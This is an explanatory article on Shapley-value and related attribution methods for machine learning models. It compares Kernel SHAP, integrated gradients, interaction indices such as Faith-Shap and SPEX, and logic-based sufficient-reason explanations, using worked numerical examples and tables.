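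With these weights and every coalition included, the best fit gives exactly the Shapley values. In the three-input example, each of the six coalitions between empty and full has a weight of 1/3, and the best-fitting scores are 4, 1 and 1. These scores imply an output of 5 when only a and b are present, but the model outputs 4, and an output of 1 for b alone, but the model outputs 0. Sundararajan and Najmi call attributions "a kind of forced linearization", and these errors are the part of the model's behavior that the linear summary misses.

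In practice, Kernel SHAP solves the regression on a sample of coalitions, which can still take many model runs. With a background of 100 cases, explaining one prediction with a sample of 1,000 coalitions takes 100,000 runs.

A third approach trains a second network to output the scores directly. At each training step, the network returns n scores for an input, and a coalition S is drawn at random. The loss is the squared gap between v(S) − v(∅) and the sum of the scores for the inputs in S. If the coalitions are drawn in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights, and the scores are shifted to satisfy completeness, a sufficiently flexible network that minimizes this loss returns the Shapley values. After training, each explanation takes one pass through the second network, which is useful when there are many predictions to explain. But the network can be wrong about an unusual input in ways you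 can't detect from its scores, so it is sensible to compare a few of its answers with a long sampling run.

Some shortcuts use the model's internal structure and no longer satisfy the Shapley axioms. Deep SHAP, for example, applies the Shapley value layer by layer instead of to the whole network. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a product of three inputs, all equal to 1, with a baseline of zeros. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, the third gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each. If it starts with the second and third inputs instead, the first gets 1/2. Both networks compute the same function, and the Shapley value for the whole network is 1/3 for each input.

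### Integrated gradients

The Shapley value switches each input from its baseline value to its actual value in one jump. Integrated gradients instead moves all the inputs together, in a straight line from the baseline r to the input x, and adds up each input's effect along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

The derivative is the output's sensitivity to a tiny change in input i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline r to 1 at the full input x. In practice, a program averages the derivative over points on the line. The scores add up to f(x) − f(r), so completeness also holds here.

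Integrated gradients corresponds to a cost-sharing rule by Aumann and Shapley, which extends the Shapley value to continuous quantities. To show the link, Sundararajan and Najmi divide each input's change into m small steps and treat every step as a separate player. Adding the steps in random order traces a staircase from the baseline to the input. As m grows, the staircases approach the straight line between those points, and for a smooth function the sum of the Shapley values for each input's steps approaches its integrated-gradients attribution.

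Feng and colleagues show that, given the same baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on any smooth model without interactions and on plain products of inputs, and therefore on sums of these such as 4a + 2bc. They differ on ab². For a = b = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b. ab² and ab are equal whenever a and b are each 0 or 1. The Shapley values here use only the model's outputs at those four points, so they are the same for both models, whereas integrated gradients also depends on how the function behaves between those points.

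Two examples from Sundararajan and Najmi show how much the results can differ. Both use inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zeros.

| Function | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |
| the smaller of x₁ and x₂ | 0 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

For the cube, integrated gradients divides the total of 216 in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. For the minimum, integrated gradients and the Shapley value give different but defensible answers. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₂ because it is the smaller input all along the line. The Shapley value divides the credit equally because neither input can raise the minimum above 0 on its own.

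Integrated gradients and the Shapley value also run the model on different altered inputs. With a black image as the baseline, integrated gradients uses darker versions of the whole photograph, while the Shapley value uses mixtures of black and original pixels, which look less like real photographs. But integrated gradients needs a derivative, so it can't be used on tree ensembles. Feng and colleagues fitted neural networks to data simulated from two known functions, with at most eight inputs, and found no large differences between the two methods. They conclude that users can choose whichever is more convenient, and they prefer the Shapley version because it also works for trees. Their simulations give little support for extending that advice to image networks.

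### Repeated runs and retrained models

Estimation error can change which inputs an explanation ranks highest. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) opens with a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently classified as a bad risk. One run of the explainer listed savings, employment history and the length of the loan as the top three reasons. Another run, on the same model and applicant, listed three different reasons: the checking account, existing credit lines and credit history.

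Hwang and colleagues used two random seeds to separate two sources of variation in explanations, testing six types of model on three datasets. One seed controlled the training and selection of the model, and the other controlled Kernel SHAP, mainly by redrawing the background of 50 or 100 cases. Changing only the first seed shows how much explanations differ between retrained models, and changing only the second shows how much they differ between repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on one model.

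| Dataset | People | Features | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | retraining the model |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | retraining the model |
| ACS Income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 8 | rerunning the explainer |

The two sources of disagreement call for different responses. Retrained models may use the inputs differently, and if they do, their explanations should differ. Disagreement between runs on one model gives no information about the model.

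Hwang and colleagues attribute the result for ACS Income to a background too small to represent high-dimensional data, but ACS Income has only eight features, half as many as German Credit. Eight features give 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, few enough to evaluate them all, so the variation more likely comes from redrawing the background. A larger background should reduce it. Fixing the seed would make the scores repeatable, but they would still depend on which 100 people were in the first draw.

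How unstable the explanations look depends on the measure. The usual one is the Euclidean distance between two lists of scores, which was mostly close to zero in this study. The study also compared the top three features using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of all the features listed that appear in only one of the two lists. It is 0 if all three features match, 0.5 if two do, 0.8 if one does and 1 if none do. On this measure, disagreement was much higher, especially for neural networks.

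A small example shows how both can be true.

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| C | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| D | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| E | 0.047 | 0.050 |

The Euclidean distance between the runs is about 0.0045, which is tiny compared with a score of 0.3. But the top three features are A, B and C in the first run and A, E and D in the second, a Jaccard distance of 0.8. German Credit shows the same pattern, with one dominant feature followed by several nearly tied ones. This matters little to a reader who sees the scores, but an applicant who receives only a list of three reasons may get a different list each time. ACS Income is more worrying because the scores of the top features vary a lot.

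Scores for confident predictions varied less from run to run, but they were also smaller, so small changes could still reorder the lists.

Hwang and colleagues report that disagreement in the top three features often approached a randomized baseline. They generated the baseline's pairs of rankings by disturbing a shared ranking, rather than shuffling the features completely, and chose the amount of disturbance to match the variability they had observed. Disagreement close to this baseline therefore doesn't mean that the top three are random. The direct comparison between repeated runs is stronger evidence.

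### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Even exact scores are unique only for a given v. One model can have many value functions, and the axioms hold for each of them. For BOTH, with a = b = 1, three choices of reference give three answers:

| Reference | v with no inputs present | Difference to share | Score for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 and b = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| all four combinations equally likely | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/8 |
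| a and b both 0 or both 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Sundararajan and Najmi list many versions of the Shapley value from the literature and argue that, because these versions disagree, the usual appeal to uniqueness is meaningless. The axioms constrain v, but users care about the model f, and the two can depend on different inputs. Under conditional absence, for example, an input that f ignores can still change v and receive credit.

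Their remedy is to state the axioms for f itself. Baseline Shapley uses the single-baseline convention for v. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity (additivity extended to weighted sums), dummy, symmetry and two further axioms, given some technical conditions:

- **Affine scale invariance:** changing the units or zero point of an input doesn't change its score. A temperature gets the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.
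- **Demand monotonicity:** if the output never falls as an input rises, raising that input can't lower its score.

The proof turns attribution into a cost-sharing problem, for which economists had already proved a matching theorem. It shifts and flips the inputs so that the baseline is zero and no value is negative, then writes the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease.

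This is an improvement, since the dummy axiom now applies to inputs that the model ignores. But replacing demand monotonicity with another axiom, proportionality, singles out integrated gradients instead. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs, as in the 5 to 1 division of the cube. Neither axiom is obviously more compelling, so choosing between the methods means choosing between the axioms. The user also has to choose the baseline r, and the theorem provides no basis for that choice.

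### Doubts about additivity

Game theorists have long had reservations about additivity. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in a textbook quoted by Kumar and colleagues, call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". In *Fairness in Coalitional Games* (2025), Endriss finds the case for completeness, symmetry and dummy convincing but notes that some may disagree with additivity. The problem is that the sum of two games has no clear meaning. If the same people play two unrelated games, it's not obvious why a fair division of the combined winnings must be the sum of the separate divisions.

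The objection is weaker for models, because many models are sums. Kumar and colleagues, though critics of Shapley explanations, defend additivity using linear models. If f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ and the inputs are independent, the Shapley value of input i is βᵢ times xᵢ minus its average, or βᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is what most people would expect. Without additivity, a method could give equal shares to every input that isn't a dummy, so a linear model's largest and smallest effects would get the same score.

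Linear models need additivity to fix their scores only if the dummy axiom is weak. Endriss uses a stronger version, in which a player who adds the same amount to every coalition receives exactly that amount. Every input to a linear model does this, so the stronger axiom fixes all the scores by itself. Additivity still matters when joint effects overlap. For 2ab + 2bc, with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, the other axioms require only that a and c get the same score and that the total is 4, so scores of 4/3 each would be allowed. Additivity requires dividing each product separately, which gives a, b and c scores of 1, 2 and 1.

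Kumar and colleagues consider Shapley values uninformative for products. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the output, however large or small its value. With inputs of 10, 2 and 0.1, the output is 2 and each score is 2/3. Their complaint is fair if the scores are supposed to show which change would move the output most. But the equal split seems reasonable as a division of credit, since replacing any one input with its average of zero makes the product zero.

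A result in game theory makes additivity harder to reject. Neyman (1989) proved in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms determine the Shapley value even if they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of the one in question. For a model, these subgames are versions of v with some inputs permanently absent, so the argument never has to combine the model with an unrelated one.

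The other result, by H. Peyton Young, replaces additivity and dummy with strong monotonicity: if an input adds at least as much to every coalition in one model as in another, its score in the first must be at least as high. The Shapley value is again the only division that satisfies this condition together with completeness and symmetry. Giving all non-dummies equal shares violates strong monotonicity. If 4a + 2bc becomes 4a + 8bc, a still adds 4 to every coalition, but its equal share rises from 2 to 4.

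## Interactions: credit for inputs that act together

The Shapley axioms determine how to divide a joint effect among single inputs, but they assume that each input should get exactly one number. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a film review that contains the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". These scores may be correct shares of the credit, but they suggest that the classifier counts "fails" as praise, when only the combination is positive.

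Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, found similar cases by scoring pairs of words as well as single words in film reviews classified by a version of the language model BERT. In "I have never forgot this movie", "never" and "forgot" each scored below zero, but the pair scored +0.818. In a review that mentioned a film's "only good" element, both words scored above zero, but the pair scored −0.375. A method that gives only one score per word has to merge these opposing effects.

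### Dividends

The proof that the Shapley value is unique split v into blocks, one for each set of inputs. The size of the block for a set T is its dividend, m(T), which is the part of v that appears only when all of T is present:

m(T) = sum over every L within T of (−1)^(|T| − |L|) × v(L)

For a single input, this is v({i}) − v(∅), the input's effect on its own. For a pair, it is

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

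The last term is needed because subtracting both single-input values removes v(∅) twice. The signs keep alternating for larger sets, following the inclusion-exclusion rule used in counting.

| Set | Dividend in EITHER | Dividend in BOTH |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| a and b | −1 | 1 |

In EITHER, each input alone produces the whole output, so the pair's dividend of −1 corrects for counting that output twice. In BOTH, neither input produces any output alone, so the pair's dividend equals the whole output. Adding v(∅) to the dividends of all nonempty subsets of S gives v(S), so the dividends and v(∅) together keep all the information in v.

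Dividends depend on the baseline, like everything else calculated from v. Suppose EITHER receives a = 0 and b = 0, and the baseline is a = 1 and b = 1. A single input of 1 is enough for an output of 1, so the output falls to 0 only if both inputs change. The single dividends are therefore 0, and the pair's is −1, which is the whole change in output.

Interactions also depend on the output scale. In the earlier example of two cues that each add 4 to a logit, the pair's dividend is zero on the logit scale, but on the probability scale it is 0.998 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.119, or about −0.645. This strong interaction comes entirely from converting the logit to a probability.

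### Three ways to count a joint effect

With every input present, v is the sum of all the dividends. Removing i leaves only the dividends of sets that don't contain i, so the removal score is the sum of m(T) over every set T that contains i. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its set. Adding i to an empty input changes v by only i's own dividend, m({i}).

| Score for input i | Formula | a in EITHER | a in BOTH |
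|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | m({i}) | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | sum of m(T)/\|T\| over every T containing i | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Removal score | sum of m(T) over every T containing i | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

All three scores agree if every dividend for two or more inputs is zero. Otherwise, the sum of the removal scores includes each pair's dividend twice, each triple's three times and so on, which is why it was 0 for EITHER and 2 for BOTH.

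Comparing each input's effect alone with its removal score tests for interactions in only 2n + 2 runs with a single baseline, but it can miss interactions when dividends cancel. Suppose AT LEAST TWO outputs 1 if two or more of its three inputs are 1. With all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has −2. Every input has an effect alone of 0 and a removal score of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the two scores match even though the inputs interact. Each input's Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

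### When the model is a product

When a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, Shapley values split the credit equally, which Kumar and colleagues object to. Dividends explain this split too. If any input is absent, v is 0, so the only nonzero dividend is that of all d inputs together. That dividend equals f(x) and is shared equally, so each input's Shapley value is f(x)/d. Each input's effect alone is 0, and its removal score is f(x).

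This result depends on the averages being zero. For two inputs of 10 and 2, with averages of zero, the output of 20 splits into 10 and 10. If both averages are 1, the inputs have individual dividends of 9 and 1 and a joint dividend of 9, so their Shapley values are 13.5 and 5.5. The larger input now gets more credit because each input has an effect of its own.

Reporting the joint dividend shows that the output requires every input, but it still doesn't rank them. An input's size also doesn't show how much the output would respond to a change in it. With the earlier inputs of 10, 2 and 0.1, raising the 10 by one takes the output from 2 to 2.2, while raising the 0.1 by one takes it to 22. Running the model on the changes of interest shows which one matters most.

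### Scoring pairs

A pair's dividend measures its joint effect when no other inputs are present. The pairwise Shapley interaction index averages the joint effect over coalitions of the other inputs:

I(i, j) = sum over all S without i and j of [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

The Shapley interaction index for two inputs is the sum of m(T)/(|T| − 1) over every set T that contains both, where m(T) is the dividend of T. For a single input, the index equals the ordinary Shapley value.

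Sundararajan and two colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index in 2020. It requires choosing an order, which is the size of the largest set that gets a score. With an order of 2, each single input gets its own dividend, and the dividend of any larger set is split equally among the pairs inside it. A triple contains three pairs, so each pair gets a third of the triple's dividend.

Faith-Shap extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP by adding a term for every set up to the chosen order, with the same weights.

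All three indices satisfy additivity, symmetry and the dummy axiom in versions extended to sets of inputs. They differ in whether they satisfy completeness and in the extra condition that uniquely determines each index.

| Index | Complete? | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | no | A pair's score is one input's score with the other always present, minus its score with the other always absent. |
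| Shapley-Taylor | yes | Effects that need more inputs than the chosen order go only to the largest sets scored. |
| Faith-Shap | yes | The scores are a weighted best fit to v. |

For f = 4a + 2bc, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both assign 4 to a, 2 to the pair of b and c, and 0 to everything else. The Shapley interaction index also assigns 2 to the pair, but it assigns another 1 each to b and c, so its scores add up to 8 although the difference to explain is 6.

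At order 2, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap can disagree only if three or more inputs interact. All three inputs interact in both AT LEAST TWO and ALL THREE, which outputs 1 only if all three are 1.

| Index | ALL THREE, each input | ALL THREE, each pair | AT LEAST TWO, each input | AT LEAST TWO, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
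| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

For AT LEAST TWO, Shapley-Taylor gives all the credit to pairs, while Faith-Shap gives it all to single inputs. Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores for AT LEAST TWO and ALL THREE because, when inputs are interchangeable, it uses only the outputs with no inputs, one input and all inputs present, which are the same for both models. Faith-Shap distinguishes the models, but it gives each input of ALL THREE a negative score even though no input ever lowers the output. The negative scores improve the fit to the model's outputs, which are 0 with one or two inputs present. Faith-Shap's scores imply −1/6 with one input and 1/6 with two.

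Tsai and colleagues use a game with 11 workers to argue for Faith-Shap. A lone worker produces nothing. In groups of two or more, each worker contributes 1 unit and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. One would expect each pair to score about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives 0 and Shapley-Taylor gives +0.1. Shapley-Taylor scores each worker by what that worker produces alone, which is nothing, so it divides the total output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs.

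Tsai and colleagues' second example is less convincing. Eleven relatives consider running wind turbines that bring in 3 units each, and building several at once reduces the cost per turbine. Tsai and colleagues therefore expect a positive score for pairs. Faith-Shap gives 0.07, but Shapley-Taylor gives −0.29. However, the family already owns one turbine, so a single relative earns 3 at no cost, while two who build together earn only about 1.8. A negative score fairly describes that pair on its own. The two indices disagree because Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small groups, while Faith-Shap fits groups of all sizes.

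### Finding interactions among many inputs

A 100-word text has 4,950 pairs of words and more than 75 million sets of five. Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find important interactions without checking every set. It assumes sparsity, meaning that a few interactions explain most of the output and that each involves only a few inputs.

SPEX first rewrites v as a Fourier transform, which also has one coefficient for each set of inputs and can be converted into dividends. Fourier coefficients are more robust to noise than dividends. A dividend for five inputs adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so independent errors of equal size in those outputs grow by a factor of √32, or nearly six. Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all coalitions, so small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in the coefficient.

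The algorithm then chooses which words to mask so that the coefficients fall into bins, and measures the total in each bin. If few coefficients are large, a bin with a large total probably contains only one of them. To find out which set of inputs that coefficient belongs to, SPEX changes the masks in a planned sequence. Each change either flips the coefficient's sign or leaves it unchanged, depending on which inputs are in the set. A standard decoder for error-correcting codes can then identify the set from the pattern of signs, despite some noise. SPEX subtracts that coefficient from the bins and repeats the process.

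In the main experiments, this took 27,648 model runs for inputs with 37 to 92 parts and 43,008 for inputs with 974 to 1,992 parts. The number of runs grows slowly with length but is high even for short inputs. An input of 11 words or fewer has at most 2,048 coalitions, so running every coalition takes fewer runs.

To measure accuracy, Kang and colleagues used each explanation to predict the model's output on 10,000 randomly masked copies of the input. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average output. These are the results for film reviews:

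| Words in review | SPEX | LIME | Pairwise Faith-Shap | Average number of terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 370 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 150 |
| 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | too slow to run | 100 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | too slow to run | 82 |

Including interactions clearly improves the predictions, though less on some tasks than on others. For arithmetic and counting questions about passages of 256 to 511 words, SPEX scored 0.48 and the best method without interactions scored 0.44. Kernel SHAP's scores fell below zero for most of the longer reviews, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage because random masks hide about half the words, whereas Kernel SHAP gives most weight to coalitions that are nearly full or nearly empty.

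Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large language model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by training a proxy that needs little compute, an ensemble of boosted decision trees, to predict the model's output from which parts are masked. The interactions are then read off the trees. This method relies on a second assumption, called hierarchy, that if a set of inputs has a large Fourier coefficient, so do most of the sets formed by leaving one input out. In 20 samples from two tasks, more than 80% of those smaller sets also had large coefficients.

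The hierarchy assumption is milder than it may seem. BOTH satisfies it despite having no single-input dividends, because its Fourier coefficients for a, b and the pair are all the same size. A model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 violates it, because its single-input coefficients are zero. Such models are also hard for tree-building algorithms to learn, since splitting on either input alone does not improve the predictions.

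ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs. For an input with n parts, Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n log₂ n masks, or 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words. On average, the explanations predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one score per part. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full proxy.

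These interactions are still the proxy's, and the proxy may differ from the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ProxySHAP. It calculates the proxy's interactions exactly, estimates the interactions in the proxy's errors from the same model runs, and adds the two. Additivity justifies the sum because v is the proxy plus its errors.

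The correction helps when there are few inputs but can add more noise than it removes. For interactions of up to k inputs, Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 inputs or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1). With 1,000 inputs, the second condition requires far more than 1,000 runs for pairs and far more than a million for triples. When they explained how CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored 200 image-caption pairs, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

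Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually had the lowest error, often by several orders of magnitude, and it ran on inputs with more than 1,000 parts. Error here is the distance from the exact interaction index, which is a more direct test than predicting masked outputs. Exact values are hard to obtain, so for tabular models with more than 25 inputs, Thies and colleagues used tree ensembles as the models to be explained. This may favour ProxySHAP, because its proxy is also made of trees. But the method kept its advantage on language, image and graph models, so the use of tree ensembles probably doesn't account for the whole result.

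### Too many terms, and more than one index

An input with n parts has 2ⁿ − 1 dividends, besides v(∅). The list of nonzero dividends is short if they are sparse, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if they aren't. Redundancy is especially awkward for dividends. If a document states a fact ten times and a model needs only one copy, every nonempty set of copies has a dividend of +1 or −1, so this simple rule takes 1,023 terms. Listing the effects of removing inputs from the full document would take only one term, a fall of 1 when all ten copies are gone. The length of the list therefore depends on the form of the explanation as well as on the model.

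Even a short list of interactions may be too much for a reader. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because of information overload. The experiment did not test interaction scores, but a list of overlapping sets of words is harder to read than a list of single words. Kang and colleagues add that going through interactions by hand can be slow.

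One reply is that the list can be shorter than the input. The longest film reviews had more than 1,000 words but needed only 82 terms on average. An explainer can also merge inputs that act together, so "never fails" gets a single score. Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, describes a similar approach that combines the two blood pressure readings in medical data because treatments usually change both.

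The extra terms can also be useful. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Ordinary Shapley scores attributed the errors mainly to the words "pulling" and "lever". The last sentence of the prompt was an irrelevant remark about not having stretched. SPEX gave many of its words negative scores and found an interaction among "you haven't yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is only one prompt, but the deletion tests the explanation directly.

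Choosing an index is a harder problem. Uniqueness was one of the main attractions of the Shapley value, but the four axioms allow many indices when extended to sets, so each proposal adds a condition to select one. Faith-Shap is unique only among indices that are weighted best fits, a reasonable but additional restriction. The order is also a choice, and changing it can change the scores of single inputs.

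Pliatsika argues that different settings answer different questions, so explainers should disclose their settings instead of looking for one correct explanation. The paper proposes a standard card for disclosing them. Disclosure would help, but the card has no separate entry for the interaction index, which Pliatsika says has a large impact on explanations. Readers would also need to know what question each index answers.

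The dividends are unique once v is fixed, and the indices are different summaries of them. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap reproduce the dividends exactly if no interaction involves more inputs than the chosen order. Kang and colleagues tested whether allowing larger sets improves predictions of the model's output, using Faith-Banzhaf, a relative of Faith-Shap that weights all coalitions equally. For film reviews of 16 to 31 words, allowing triples as well as pairs raised R² from 0.93 to 0.98, so the choice of index should matter little. For questions about Wikipedia articles, with 8 to 15 sentences as inputs, R² was 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with sets of four. Scores for pairs alone would leave out much of the model's behaviour there, and different indices could divide the larger effects very differently.

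## Sufficient reasons: which inputs guarantee the output

Interaction scores are still based on how v changes as inputs are added. Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang, computer scientists who apply formal logic to machine learning, think an explanation should instead identify which input values guarantee the output. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they count an input as helping to explain an output only if it belongs to a minimal set of input values that guarantees it, meaning that the guarantee would fail if any value were removed from the set. Shapley values often give credit to inputs that belong to no such set, and sometimes give none to inputs that do, so Huang and Marques-Silva consider the scores misleading.

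### Guaranteeing an output and changing it

A set S of inputs is sufficient for the output f(x) if

f(y) = f(x) for every possible input y that agrees with x on S

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any input is removed. One output can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs for which changing their values could change the output while all other inputs stay the same. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and treat them as answers to "Why?" and contrastive explanations as answers to "Why not something else?".

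For the two small models, with a = 1 and b = 1, these are:

| Model | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EITHER | {a} and {b} | {a, b} |
| BOTH | {a, b} | {a} and {b} |

Every sufficient reason shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, one could change the output without changing the inputs that are supposed to guarantee it. So the inputs that appear in at least one sufficient reason are the same ones that appear in at least one contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang call these inputs relevant and all others irrelevant. Keeping or changing the output never requires an irrelevant input.

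A search can find one sufficient reason by starting with all n inputs, dropping them one at a time, and restoring any whose removal breaks the guarantee. This takes only n checks, but each check has to cover every possible value of the dropped inputs. For many models, that requires an automated logical solver rather than a few model runs.

### An irrelevant input with a nonzero score

Suppose EITHER receives a = 1 and b = 0, and all four combinations of a and b are equally likely in the background.

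| Coalition | Expected output | Guarantees an output of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| neither input | 3/4 | no |
| a alone | 1 | yes |
| b alone | 1/2 | no |
| a and b | 1 | yes |

The only sufficient reason is {a}, so b is irrelevant. The Shapley value of a is 3/8, the average of 1 − 3/4 and 1 − 1/2. Although b is irrelevant, it still has a Shapley value of −1/8, the average of 1/2 − 3/4 and 1 − 1. *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026), a conference talk, uses a four-input version of this model and calls its irrelevant inputs "absolutely unimportant".

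Removal scores don't have this problem, because an irrelevant input always scores zero. The full input contains a sufficient reason, which never includes an irrelevant input, so replacing that input with any value leaves the output unchanged. However, relevant inputs can also score zero, as both inputs of EITHER do when a = b = 1.

### A relevant input with a score of zero

Marques-Silva's main example is a pair of decision trees with three inputs. The inputs x₁ and x₂ can be 0 or 1, and x₃ can be 0, 1 or 2.

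| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | any | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

The case to explain is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 2, for which both trees output 1. In each tree, x₁ = 1 guarantees this output and no other value of x₁ allows it, so x₁ is the only relevant input. If all 12 combinations are equally likely, the Shapley values are:

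| Tree | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.083 | −0.5 |
| Second | 0.278 | 0.028 | −0.222 |

In the first tree, x₁ scores zero because its effects cancel.

| Inputs already present | Expected output before adding x₁ | After | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.417 | 1 | −0.417 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 1.667 | 1 | −0.667 | 1/6 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 1/3 |

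The two trees differ only where x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 1, and the case being explained has neither value. Changing the outputs there from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3 moves x₁ from last place to first. The removal scores, with the same background, are 0.5, 0 and 0 for both trees.

This example depends on treating the outputs as quantities. If 0, 1, 4 and 7 are only labels for classes, averaging them is meaningless, and one would normally explain the probability of class 1 instead. The Shapley values are then 1/2, 0 and 0 for both trees, so only the relevant feature has a nonzero value.

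Changing the scale doesn't help with models that output only 0 or 1. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a model with four inputs. If x₃ = 0, the model outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. If x₃ = 1, it outputs x₁ when x₄ = 0 and x₂ when x₄ = 1. For the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1, the output is 0, and the sufficient reasons are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₄}.

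| Input | Value | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | yes | −0.125 |
| x₂ | 0 | yes | −0.333 |
| x₃ | 1 | no | 0.083 |
| x₄ | 1 | yes | 0 |

Setting x₄ to 1 makes the model copy x₂ instead of x₁ whenever x₃ = 1. This raises the expected output if x₁ is already present, because x₂ might still be 1, and lowers it by the same amount if x₂ is present instead, so the average change is zero.

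### How common the mismatches are

Marques-Silva reports a count of mismatches over all 65,536 functions of four binary inputs. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 cases to explain. The last column below shows the share of cases that are mismatches.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one | Mismatches per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 74.5 |
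| An irrelevant input outscores a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0 |
| A relevant input scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1 |
| A relevant input scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 3.96% | 0.5 |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.2 |

The comparisons here use the absolute values of the scores. Irrelevant inputs normally get nonzero scores, but the more alarming mismatches occur in a much smaller share of cases than of functions. Most of these functions are arbitrary tables of zeros and ones, so they are a poor guide to trained models.

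Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such mismatches also occur in larger functions, but their proof gives little indication of how often. For ten inputs, they show that a relevant input scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't in at least 65,534 of about 10³⁰⁸ functions. They describe their bounds as fairly loose.

### Do the scores mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva worry that a doctor or loan officer who trusts the scores will examine the wrong inputs. They quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0, and present their own examples as counterexamples.

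A defender of Shapley values can reply that b does influence EITHER. When a is unknown, learning that b = 0 lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2, and b's Shapley value of −1/8 is its average effect over the two orders. Shapley values correctly measure how each input moved the expected output, which is different from identifying which inputs guaranteed the output. No axiom is violated, because the dummy axiom applies only to inputs that never change v.

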